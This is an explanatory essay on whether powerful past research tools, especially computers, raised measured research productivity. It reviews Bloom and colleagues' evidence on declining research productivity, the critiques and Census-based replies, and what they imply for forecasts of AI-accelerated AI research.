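# Past research tools, measured research productivity, and what they imply for AI-assisted AI research

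## The argument from past research tools

AI companies now use their own systems to help with AI research, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much faster this will make AI improve. Some expect each generation of systems to speed up the development of the next, until progress is many times faster than it is today. Others expect a much smaller effect, partly because progress, as economists usually measure it, did not speed up when researchers got very powerful tools in the past, especially computers.

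Average income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. The growth rate stayed about the same through the arrival of electric power, antibiotics, the transistor, the personal computer and the internet. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that a person today has 100 million times more transistors on the desktop than people had in the 1970s, but is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices (a laborious calculation behind much of statistics and engineering) almost instantly, but a human must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, blogging as Conversable Economist (2026), asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have forecast another half-century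 of 2 percent growth.

Many of the same inventions were also research tools. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, Jones points out that they automated some of the tasks involved in creating new ideas, for instance through better scientific equipment, "yet apparently none of these innovations changed" the long-run growth rate. Meanwhile, the number of researchers rose a great deal. Research productivity is the rate of progress on some outcome divided by the research effort spent on it. If ten plant breeders raise wheat yields by 2 percent a year, and a generation later the same 2 percent takes twenty breeders, research productivity has halved. Because growth held steady while the number of researchers rose, research productivity fell during the decades in which the tools improved most.

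### The premises

The precedent argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier research tools were very powerful. They made some research tasks thousands or millions of times cheaper.
2. Researchers adopted these tools widely.
3. Nobody measured an acceleration of progress afterwards.
4. AI assistance resembles the earlier tools in the respects that matter.
5. So AI assistance will probably not sharply accelerate AI research.

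The conclusion rules out only a sharp acceleration, so it is compatible with AI saving researchers many hours a week. The first two premises are fairly safe, since hardly any scientist works without a computer.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. The 2 percent figure describes a whole national economy, but the conclusion is about one field of research, and a tool could double the speed of a single field while barely changing national income. There is also no way to observe how the United States would have grown without the tools. Growth might have stayed level because they did little, or because they did a great deal to offset a slowdown from other causes. The inference from past to future depends entirely on the fourth premise, and people who cite the precedent differ mostly in how far they trust that premise.

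### Who makes the argument

Jones supplies much of the material for this argument but does not draw its conclusion. In the same essay he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make economic growth accelerate, though he expects weak links, the tasks that machines cannot yet do, to delay the large gains. His slides from February 2026 present two scenarios. The first has billions of virtual research assistants. In the second, which he labels "business as usual", AI is only the latest great idea and growth continues at 2 percent. Some months earlier, in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he told an audience at the San Francisco Fed that a career spent studying the 2 percent line biased him towards the pessimistic story, but that he was nonetheless persuaded that this time could be different.

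*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary draft he wrote with a Stanford colleague, leaves the same choice open. It simulates the American economy under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060. Most of the difference between these results comes from the assumption about the fourth premise.

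Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led self-driving at Tesla, comes closer to holding the whole argument. He explained his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel observed that compilers, linting (automatic checks for errors in code) and better languages had all made programmers more productive without leading to an explosion. Karpathy answered that he has a hard time telling where AI begins, because he sees it as an extension of computing, on one continuum with code editors, type checkers and search engines. Programmers stopped writing assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, once compilers could write it for them. In his account, people do a bit less of the low-level work with each new tool and move up to higher-level work.

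Later in the conversation he applied this to growth. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and could not find it, because each technology spread so slowly that its effect averaged out into the same exponential curve. He expects the same of AI, including its use in research inside AI companies. Engineers there already had Google Search, code editors and autocomplete, and he sees coding agents as part of "the same speed-up of the whole thing". He accepts calling this an intelligence explosion, provided that people recognize it has been under way for decades. When Patel asked whether he meant that the growth rate would not change, he said yes.

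Karpathy also argued from experience. While he wrote nanochat, a code repository with an unusual structure, coding agents kept misreading his choices and pushing the code back towards common patterns, so autocomplete suited him better for most of the work. He concluded that the models were poor at writing code nobody had written before, which is much of what AI research requires. That part of his case rests on the models of autumn 2025 and will become outdated as they do. His historical argument doesn't have this problem, but it depends on where the record starts. Patel objected that growth had changed speed before, from about 0.2 percent a year to 2 percent with the Industrial Revolution, and that AI might bring another such change. Karpathy replied that he was suspicious of the records from before that time. A record that begins in 1870 shows a nearly straight line, while one that begins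 a few centuries earlier shows a tenfold rise in the growth rate, if the early figures are reliable.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, contains a milder version of the argument. It says that some observers, whom it does not name, see the use of AI in human-led research as mundane, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to digital spreadsheets. Workshop participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress towards very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off early. Each group could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. The first can blame a failure on poor software tooling that will soon be fixed, while the second can attribute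 a success to a task that was unusually easy to specify and check. If new evidence cannot settle the dispute in advance, that is probably part of why people turn to the precedent of past tools.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early form of the argument on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. He imagined a company that improves a set of tools, uses the improved tools to improve them further, and so pulls far ahead of everyone else. The closest attempt he knew of was by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help their makers build better ones. Engelbart understood a good deal about what such tools would look like, but no burst of progress followed. Hanson argued in *Friendly Teams* that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that a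 small team can't replace them with a few big ones. He could not recall any case in which tools that rapidly improved one another had produced sudden power. Unlike the GDP version of the argument, Hanson's is directly about self-improving tools. But it is an argument against a small group racing ahead, and it applies less to a large industry whose AI systems might themselves supply the thousands of small insights.

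### Four replies

Anyone who expects AI to accelerate AI research has to explain why earlier tools had so little effect on measured research productivity. There are four explanations to test. The tools may have accelerated research in ways the measures don't capture, offset the growing difficulty of research, sped up too few tasks, or augmented researchers without replacing them. More than one of these could be true, but they have different implications for AI.

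Research output is what can be counted, such as papers, patents or code, while progress is the improvement in knowledge or technology that these bring. A laboratory that publishes twice as many papers on a cancer has doubled its output, but if patients live no longer, it has made no progress on survival. A study's findings can depend on which of the two it measures. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that followed the patents of American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input had risen, but firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, had declined. This suggests that firms still turn research into patents as well as ever, and that the decline in growth has another cause. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) discusses work by Kapoor and Narayanan, who see a "production-progress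 gap": publications multiplied over the past century while measures of breakthroughs flattened out. They think output counts overstate what research tools contribute and that the lack of acceleration is real, and they expect AI to widen the gap.

Even people who agree on the outcome can disagree about its trend. An essay in an OECD volume describes crop yields that grow by the same absolute amount each year, so their growth rate falls from 1.5 percent to 1.0 percent as the total rises. If research effort is constant, research productivity falls when measured by percentage growth but holds steady when measured by absolute gains. If the measures hide an acceleration, the third premise fails and the precedent gives no reason to doubt that AI will bring one.

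Even if the measures are sound and growth did not speed up, the tools may still have helped a great deal. In his San Francisco talk, Jones suggested that new ideas become harder to find as the easier ones run out. With only the steam engine, or only electricity, the economy would soon have met diminishing returns, and it needed each next big invention to keep growing at 2 percent. On this account, growth would have stayed steady because better tools offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

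Economists distinguish level effects from growth effects. Suppose a field takes one step forward each year. If new software lets it take three steps in one year before it returns to one, that is a level effect. The field stays two steps ahead of where it would have been, but moves at its old speed. If the software lets it take two steps every year from then on, that is a growth effect. A series of level effects can keep growth steady when it would otherwise fall, so the statistics show no change. Large level effects can also look small when they arrive slowly. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. Spread over twenty years, that rise adds a little under 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, for those twenty years only.

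If difficulty explains the flat line, AI's effect depends on whether it arrives faster than the problems get harder. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats this as unresolved. It suggests that automated research might boost output far more than growing difficulty holds it back, and says it is unclear whether AI research already faces the slowdown or will first see a dramatic rise in productivity.

The transistor example fits best with the complaint that the tools sped up too few tasks. If calculation takes a tenth of the working time on a project, a computer that makes it nearly instant shortens the project by about a tenth, and a computer a million times faster saves hardly any more time. The other tasks have become the bottleneck, the necessary work that limits the speed of the whole project. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) uses a model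 to show that the gain from AI in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Computers have mostly been enormously productive at a modest share of tasks, so their history is a good guide to AI only if AI's share stays modest too. That could happen because some tasks resist automation, or because further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work from researchers, a possibility that Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie.

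The remaining objection is that the old tools helped researchers, whereas AI may replace them. Augmentation means that a tool makes researchers more productive but doesn't remove the need for them. A search engine finds the papers, for example, but someone still has to read them and decide what to try. Substitution means that a machine takes over a research task, so the task no longer needs human time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) bases its argument on substitution. As AI systems take over a growing share of the tasks, each advance in software speeds up more of the work that produces the next advance. Past a certain point, the number of human researchers would no longer limit the research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that if AI research effort matched human effort and kept growing fast, the following decade could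 bring more than 300 years' worth of technological progress at the usual pace. Patel made the same point to Karpathy, saying that a true replacement for a human worker is "labor itself" and that billions of them would amount to billions of extra people.

Karpathy answered that computing was labour too. Many jobs disappeared when computers took over the processing of information, and growth carried on as before. He has a point, because older tools did substitute for people at particular tasks. A tool can replace people at one task and still augment them in their job as a whole, as the compiler did when it took over writing assembly code from programmers. Charles Jones described a case from his own work in the San Francisco talk. He had spent a couple of hours at his whiteboard solving an economic model, then gave the same problem to an OpenAI reasoning model, which returned the right answer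 after five minutes. He added that he had been lucky, since the AI also makes mistakes. The AI did the task, but Jones had chosen the problem and could judge the answer. He wondered whether in two, five or ten years it could do everything he does. There was no reason to ask this about compilers. If AI turns out to be able to do everything AI researchers do, the fourth premise is false, even if the other three hold.

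## How research productivity is measured and how far it has fallen

Most of the evidence that research productivity fell while research tools improved comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version under the same title in 2020. The economists measured research productivity for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. They included single fields because national totals can mislead. An economy that keeps adding new products needs more researchers in total, even if the number working on each product and their productivity stay the same.

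### From research spending to effective researchers

The method starts from a simple identity:

growth rate of an outcome = research productivity × number of effective researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. If it were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep crop yields growing by the same percentage every year forever, and twice as many researchers would make yields grow twice as fast. Many economic models of growth assume that research productivity is constant, and Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption. They measure most outcomes in percentages, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

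Few fields have good counts of researchers going back several decades, but many have records of research spending. Spending alone would exaggerate the growth in effort, because salaries rise over time. So Bloom and colleagues divide each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of skilled people the budget could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers.

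Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million in a year when a graduate earns $50,000. Dividing spending by the wage gives 200 effective researchers. A generation later, the laboratory spends $40 million and a graduate earns $100,000, so it has 400. Its research effort has only doubled, although its budget has quadrupled. If the outcome it works on still improves by 2 percent a year, research productivity has halved.

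Dividing by a wage also adjusts for the possibility that a growing field has to hire less talented people, since it presumably pays them less and they therefore add less to the count. The method does not correct for duplicated work. If several teams chase the same idea, doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many discoveries, and some of the decline in productivity would come from crowding. Bloom and colleagues reply that productivity would still have fallen even if they halved the growth of research effort, which they consider an extreme adjustment.

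### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This equals continuous growth of 35 percent a year, a rate Bloom and colleagues treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung do many other kinds of research, so the economists counted only part of each one's research budget, based on the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors.

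Over the 43 years, research effort rose by a factor of 18 (the published version gives the increase in researchers as more than 18 times). If we set effort in 1971 at 1, research productivity fell from 35 ÷ 1 = 35 to 35 ÷ 18, or about 1.9. It fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving every ten years. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, the larger workforce would have doubled chip density about every forty days.

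The size of the decline depends on how each firm's research is weighted. Other reasonable weightings give factors between 8 and 26. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, but that figure means little because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. By all of these estimates, productivity fell while the industry's engineers had excellent computers and, increasingly, software that did much of the circuit design.

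### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The working paper repeats the calculation for more than a dozen other outcomes. Bracketed figures in the table below use a broader definition of research. For crops, the main figure includes only research on better seeds, and the bracketed one adds research on protecting crops from weeds and pests. For diseases, the main figure measures effort by the number of published clinical trials, and the bracketed one by the number of all publications on the disease.

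| Outcome | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% (−6.2%) | 7 (11) |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% (−4.4%) | 9 (16) |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% (+1.3%) | 21 (rising) |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% (−3.3%) | 11 (21) |
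| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | −5.1% (−0.6%) | 14 (116) |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −10.1% (−6.8%) | 7 (10) |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | −7.2% (−3.7%) | 10 (19) |
| Firms' sales | three decades within 1980–2015 | −11.1% | 6 |
| Firms' market value | three decades within 1980–2015 | −9.2% | 8 |
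| Firms' employment | three decades within 1980–2015 | −14.5% | 5 |
| Firms' sales per worker | three decades within 1980–2015 | −4.5% | 15 |

Total factor productivity is economic output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists often use it as a stand-in for the stock of useful ideas. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research effort rose by a factor of 23 while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Almost all of that fall comes from the growth in effort, because total factor productivity growth slowed by less than a factor of two.

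The whole-economy figure depends somewhat on which wage is used. More Americans go to college than in the past, so the average graduate may be less able, and the graduate wage may understate how much good researchers' pay has risen. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tried two alternatives. With annual wage growth one percentage point higher, research productivity declines by 4.1 percent a year, and with income per person in place of the wage, by 4.4 percent. At those rates it halves every 16 or 17 years instead of every 13.

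Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 percent a year. Research on better corn and soybean seeds grew about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. Cotton is the only case in the table where research productivity rose, and only under the broader definition of research.

For drugs, the outcome is simply the number of new compounds that the Food and Drug Administration approves each year, since that number has barely grown. Research effort rose by a factor of 9. Productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but it then partly recovered, leaving an overall decline of a factor of 5 by 2014. Meanwhile, laboratories learned to screen far more compounds. The economists also studied deaths from particular diseases, partly because a count of approvals doesn't show how important each drug is.

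The years of life saved are the product of three numbers: the disease's share of all deaths, the years of life lost by each person who dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. Suppose a disease causes a fifth of deaths and each person who dies of it loses ten years of life. If its death rate falls by 5 percent, the gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per thousand people. For all cancers, the gain per thousand people peaked at just over 100 years around 1990 and then fell to about 60 in the 2000s, while the number of trials kept rising. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each clinical trial on cancer fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

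Bloom and colleagues had no record of research spending by disease, so they used publications to measure effort in medical research. Word processors, statistical software and online databases presumably helped scientists publish more papers. If those extra papers saved no additional lives, these tools would have lowered measured research productivity without making anyone worse at research.

Among the 469 publicly listed American firms with sales data covering three decades, research effort rose on average by a factor of 3.8 and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2, though about 12 percent of the firms became more productive. The sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, on the grounds that innovation doesn't cause decline, but other ways of handling those decades give similar results. The firm-level evidence is the most contested part of the evidence. Using Census data,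 Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018.

### Germany and China

American researchers might have run short of easy discoveries before others did, because the United States has led the world in technology since the Second World War. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the firm-level method to Germany and China. The German data came from an official survey of innovation at 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017, but at most 1,317 answered often enough to be compared across two decades. German research productivity fell by 2.4 to 7.8 percent a year, depending on how firm growth was measured. The average, 5.2 percent, is almost the same as the rate for the whole American economy. Most German firms in the sample are small, but the average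 gives more weight to firms with more researchers. Boeing and Hünermund think that large firms with generous budgets account for most of the decline.

Research productivity at listed Chinese firms fell by an average of 23.8 percent a year between 2001 and 2019, a rate that would halve it every three years. Research effort at these firms grew by more than 20 percent a year, faster than sales. When Boeing and Hünermund compared the early 2010s with the late 2010s, they found a decline of only 7.3 percent a year, and they warn against projecting the earlier rate forward. In a later essay for the OECD, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, they link the change to China's shift from imitating foreign inventions to making its own. They also note that company data can mislead in general, because a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals without making the economy more productive.

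The Chinese case shows how much the rate of decline depends on the growth of effort. A government that doubles its research budget overnight will halve measured productivity if progress doesn't respond at once. So the fields with the fastest decline are not necessarily the ones where research is getting hard most quickly. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues suggest an equation in which research productivity falls as a field advances:

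growth rate of A = α × A<sup>−β</sup> × S

Here A is the level the field has reached, S is the number of effective researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β determines how quickly research gets harder as A rises. Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which A grows gives an estimate of β. For chips, the estimate is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2, and for the American economy it is 3.4.

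Each doubling of chip density lowers research productivity by only about 13 percent (β = 0.2), while each doubling of total factor productivity lowers it by a factor of more than ten (β = 3.4). Diminishing returns were therefore weaker in chip research than in the economy as a whole, even though productivity fell faster in chip research. Companies kept adding chip researchers because better chips were worth the cost, and the additional researchers used up the easier improvements sooner.

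### Whether the trend changed when computers arrived

If computers had made researchers much more productive, the decline in research productivity might have slowed or reversed as computers spread. The whole-economy series allows a rough check, with one figure for each decade. Research productivity fell by about 5.5 percent a year from the 1930s to the 1960s. It fell faster, by nearly 8 percent a year, from the 1960s to the 1980s, when computers spread through universities and company laboratories. The decline slowed to about 2.5 percent a year from the 1980s to the 2000s, when personal computers and the internet spread, and productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s.

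So the slope did change, but the timing has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps computers took decades to speed up research, as Karpathy's account of slow diffusion would suggest. But total factor productivity also rises when shops and offices make better use of computers, even if research gets no faster, and a good part of the improvement in the 1990s may have come from that. The slowdown that began around 1973 is similarly hard to interpret, since growth in the whole economy can falter for reasons unrelated to research.

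The other series are inconclusive. For cancer, research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell through the years when the internet spread. For new drugs, it fell until 2007 and then partly recovered. In the chip calculation, the economists assume a constant rate of progress, so the result could not show an acceleration. Most of the company data start too late, with American firms entering in 1980, German firms in 1992 and Chinese firms in 2001, so there is little or no earlier period for comparison.

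A gain that was large and sudden enough would still be visible in the trend. If a tool doubled every researcher's productivity within ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points a year, enough to turn a 5.3 percent decline into a rise. If the doubling took thirty years, it would add only 2.3 points a year, which is less than the trend has varied from one period to the next. Computers spread through research gradually and kept improving as they did. The series are therefore only weak evidence against a large gain that arrived slowly, although they are good evidence against a sharp jump that nothing else offset.

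### What the decline implies about tools

Research productivity is a residual, the part of progress that the growth in effort cannot explain. Bui (2025), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a set of slides about the published paper, compares it to the Solow residual, which is what remains of economic growth after economists have subtracted the contributions of labour and capital. Anything the economists did not measure as effort ends up in the residual, including better tools and useful discoveries from other fields. In growth rates:

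measured decline = rise in difficulty − gain from tools

"Difficulty" here means everything that makes progress take more effort, including duplicated work and longer approval procedures. For the American economy, the left-hand side is 5.3 percent a year. Difficulty therefore rose by 5.3 percent a year if tools contributed nothing, or by 8.3 percent if tools made researchers 3 percent more productive each year. The data fit any pair of rates in which difficulty grew 5.3 percentage points faster than the contribution of tools, so measuring this series more precisely would not show how much computers helped.

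At the aggregate rate of decline, research productivity halves every thirteen years, so a new tool that doubled every researcher's productivity would offset thirteen years of decline. A tool that made every researcher 20 percent more productive would offset about three and a half years, and one that made them ten times as productive would offset 43. The measured decline already includes the contribution of tools, so keeping research productivity constant would require an additional doubling from tools every thirteen years.

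This arithmetic assumes that difficulty rises at a steady pace whatever researchers do. In the equation with β, difficulty rises with progress, so a field that moves faster runs into harder problems sooner. If effort grows just fast enough to keep economic growth steady, and a tool then doubles research productivity once, productivity falls back to its starting level after about eight years instead of thirteen. Even a tool this powerful has only a level effect, in which the economy stays about thirteen years ahead of where it would have been.

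Computers also count as research effort. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing the whole research budget, including equipment and materials, by the wage. Suppose a laboratory with ten researchers buys computers that cost as much as two more salaries. It now has twelve effective researchers. If the computers make the ten people 20 percent faster, progress and effort both rise by 20 percent, and measured research productivity stays the same. A tool raises measured productivity only if it increases progress by a larger percentage than it increases effort.

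If computing gets a thousand times cheaper and a laboratory spends the same amount on it, measured research effort doesn't change, so any additional progress raises research productivity. Most of the improvement in computing reached researchers as more computation for the same money, so the productivity figures should include its benefits.

Spending on software and equipment may have inflated the count of researchers, which could explain some of the measured decline in research productivity, but probably not most of it. The whole-economy measure is especially exposed to this problem because it includes investment in software, and even in music, books and films, along with research. But the online appendix compares this measure with the number of full-time researchers in the United States, and the two grew at very similar rates. Bui also lists results from a census of manufacturing firms in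 the published version. Research productivity there fell by 7.8 percent a year when the economists measured effort by spending, and by 6.0 percent when they counted scientists.

The same convention will affect how these statistics count AI. If a company spends as much on running AI systems as it would cost to employ a thousand engineers, this method adds a thousand effective researchers to its total. Even if the company's research moves much faster, its measured research productivity will rise only if the AI systems contribute more than a thousand average researchers would.

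## Disputes over whether research has really slowed

The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found depends partly on measuring progress in percentages. In *Should-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) agreed that ideas are becoming harder to find in this sense, but asked "why should that be the benchmark?" He also was not surprised that innovations add less to people's wellbeing once people are much richer.

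### The choice of yardstick

A critique by the writer Alexey Guzey and four co-authors gives an invented example of a wheat field that yields 100 bushels an acre in 1970, with the yield growing by 3 percent, or 3 bushels, a year. The growth rate gradually slips to 2 percent. By 2010 the yield is about 270 bushels and grows by 5.4 bushels a year, while the number of researchers is unchanged. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a third if measured by percentage growth, but risen by 80 percent if measured by bushels added each year.

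With real data, measured research productivity can depend enormously on how we define an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that the yearly increase in transistors per chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period. So research productivity fell by a factor of 18 if an idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, or rose by a factor of about 64,000 if it adds a fixed number.

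The choice of scale matters less for the precedent argument than it seems from these figures. American incomes were already rising by more dollars each generation before computers existed, so measuring growth in dollars shows acceleration through most of the record without showing what computers added. A sudden jump in speed would be visible on either scale, while a gradual change can appear on only one.

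### Guzey's other criticisms, and the reply

Guzey and colleagues also object that the scale changes from field to field. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips and crops in percentages but progress in medicine in years of life, because life expectancy has tended to rise by steady amounts. Yet crop yields have also risen by steady amounts, and so has American total factor productivity since 1950. The critics argue that fitting the scale to a field's past makes output look constant by design, so the results reflect only the growing number of researchers. This argument goes too far, because the years of life saved from cancer rose and then fell by about 40 percent, which could not have happened if the scale fixed the output in advance.

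For chips, where growth really is exponential, the critics try to explain away the 18-fold rise in research effort. Counting semiconductor research more narrowly reduces the rise to 8-fold, a figure the original paper also gives. The critics then assume that half of this research served other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells, which leaves a 4-fold rise. They account for the rest by supposing that the best engineers left for software and that the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies make research twice as difficult, which would mean that chip ideas have become twice as easy to find.

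They present this as a hypothetical exercise and think it implausible that the effort needed actually stayed constant. The assumption about talent makes the biggest difference, and it is loosely extrapolated from studies of mathematically gifted young people. Bureaucracy explains part of the decline but doesn't remove it, since it would still be a reason progress takes more effort.

Their objection to total factor productivity is more serious. Bloom told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that individual fields obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. Only a measure of the whole economy can answer that, but total factor productivity is a poor measure of innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent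 and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had doubled. Free products also distort it, because recorded sales fell when Wikipedia displaced printed encyclopedias, even though readers gained.

A big enough error of this kind could hide an acceleration. If incomes had really grown by 4 percent a year for the past thirty years while the statistics showed only 2 percent, people would now be about 80 percent better off than the statistics indicate. Guzey and colleagues ask readers on a salary of $200,000 whether they would rather give up the internet or half their pay. Anyone who would keep the internet values it at $100,000 a year or more, nearly all of it missing from GDP. That is a hidden gain of at least 50 percent, but the question is aimed at people who spend most of their day online. Unrecorded inventions could hide a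 doubling of growth only if the average person valued them at least as highly.

Bloom, Jones and their co-authors replied in September 2021, and the critique prints their reply in an appendix. They wrote that they study exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit and because exponential growth has raised living standards for more than a century. They argued that if some fields grow only by steady amounts while research effort multiplies, exponential growth is even harder to sustain. They also asked whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

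The reply answers the complaint about scales when the question is about growth, but it doesn't defend total factor productivity as a measure of innovation.

### Growth without harder ideas

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything that stops good ideas from being used will look like poor research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of farmers who don't buy improved seeds, which would make yields stagnate and plant breeders appear unproductive. Two research teams have used confidential Census data to separate research from what happens afterwards.

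Fort and colleagues wrote the patent study whose abstract Marginal Revolution quoted. In the 2026 version, they match American patents to records of nearly all private employers outside farming. The data run from 1977 to 2021, but the analysis counts only patents that firms applied for by 2016. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level overall, but ended below that level among publicly listed firms, the kind in Bloom's sample. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of firms. Listed firms' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent, and manufacturers' share fell from above 70 to 30 percent.

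Patent counts might also rise because firms patent more trivial inventions. To check for this, the economists counted breakthroughs, which they define as patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the rise of the personal computer and the internet, then fell, but ended above their starting level. They also followed individual firms. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent typically obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it obtained about 4.6 percent more.

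They then compared patents with growth and found that the link had become stronger. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. The decline since the early 1990s is in the growth not explained by each firm's patents, size and age, and it affects patenting firms in general.

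Patents per dollar is based on the absolute number of new patents rather than percentage growth in the stock, and the choice between the two matters here too. Adding 10 patents increases a firm's stock by 10 percent if it has 100, but by only 5 percent if it has 200. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that higher research spending can bring more new patents without making the stock grow faster in percentage terms, but they find that the growth rate of the national stock increased over the period. Many ideas never become patents, however, and those may have become harder to find.

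Ando and colleagues related research spending directly to productivity, without using patents. They linked government research surveys to more than 670,000 annual records of individual manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2018, then compared each plant's total factor productivity, relative to other plants in the same industry, with its parent company's research spending in the previous year. Ten percent more research spending went with about 0.1 percent higher productivity up to 1991 and 0.19 percent higher productivity from 2008. The results were almost the same when they replaced actual spending with the amount predicted by tax credits and each firm's usual spending. This suggests that firms were not simply spending more on research when they expected a good year.

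Using the common assumption that research loses 15 percent of its commercial value each year, the economists also calculated that one more dollar of accumulated research brought in about 9 cents of revenue a year in the earliest period and 23.5 cents in the latest.

Ando and colleagues explain the economy's slow growth by obsolescence. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979, soon faced more than 18 rivals and lost its lead after Lotus brought out a better product in 1983. When a product is overtaken like this, much of the research behind it stops earning money. They estimate, from how firms cut research when their rivals spend more, that research lost at least 12 percent of its value a year in the first period and 31 percent in the last. At those rates, it would stay valuable for an average of about eight years in the first period and three in the last. The estimates are rough, but they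 suggest how firms could earn more from research while the economy gains less. More of the research goes into replacing recent products, and each innovation has less time to pay off.

Even so, their findings are closer to Bloom's than their paper's title suggests. Their equation links the level of a firm's productivity to its accumulated research, so a firm whose stock of research stays constant gets no further growth from it, and steady growth still requires more and more research. Their measure of productivity also uses revenue, so a firm that gains the power to charge higher prices can look more productive.

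An Asterisk article emphasizes a different way for growth to slow, which economists call declining allocative efficiency. Suppose half of all workers are at a firm that makes 10 units per worker and half are at a firm that makes 20. The average is 15. If the weaker firm's share of workers rises to 60 percent, the average falls to 14, although neither firm has become less productive. The article cites research in which American firms' own productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive firms gained market share. The cause is unclear. Dominant firms may be blocking competitors, or regulation may make it hard for new firms to enter.

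Neither Census study isolates the effect of computers on research, but Ando and colleagues provide a hint. In industries with above-average computer spending per worker, additional research was associated with about twice the productivity gain seen elsewhere, though those industries may differ in other ways. Patents per research dollar rose only about 1.2 percent a year. The rise per researcher would be somewhat higher, since salaries rose faster than prices, but still tiny compared with the improvement in computing over the same decades.

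### Measures of science itself

Much of science produces neither patents nor sales, so researchers have to measure its progress in other ways. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) used an index of disruption based on citations. A study counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it relied on, and as an extension of existing work if they usually cite both. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* (2025) summarizes the results as showing that disruptive work makes up an ever smaller share of papers and patents, while the number of breakthroughs has stayed roughly constant.

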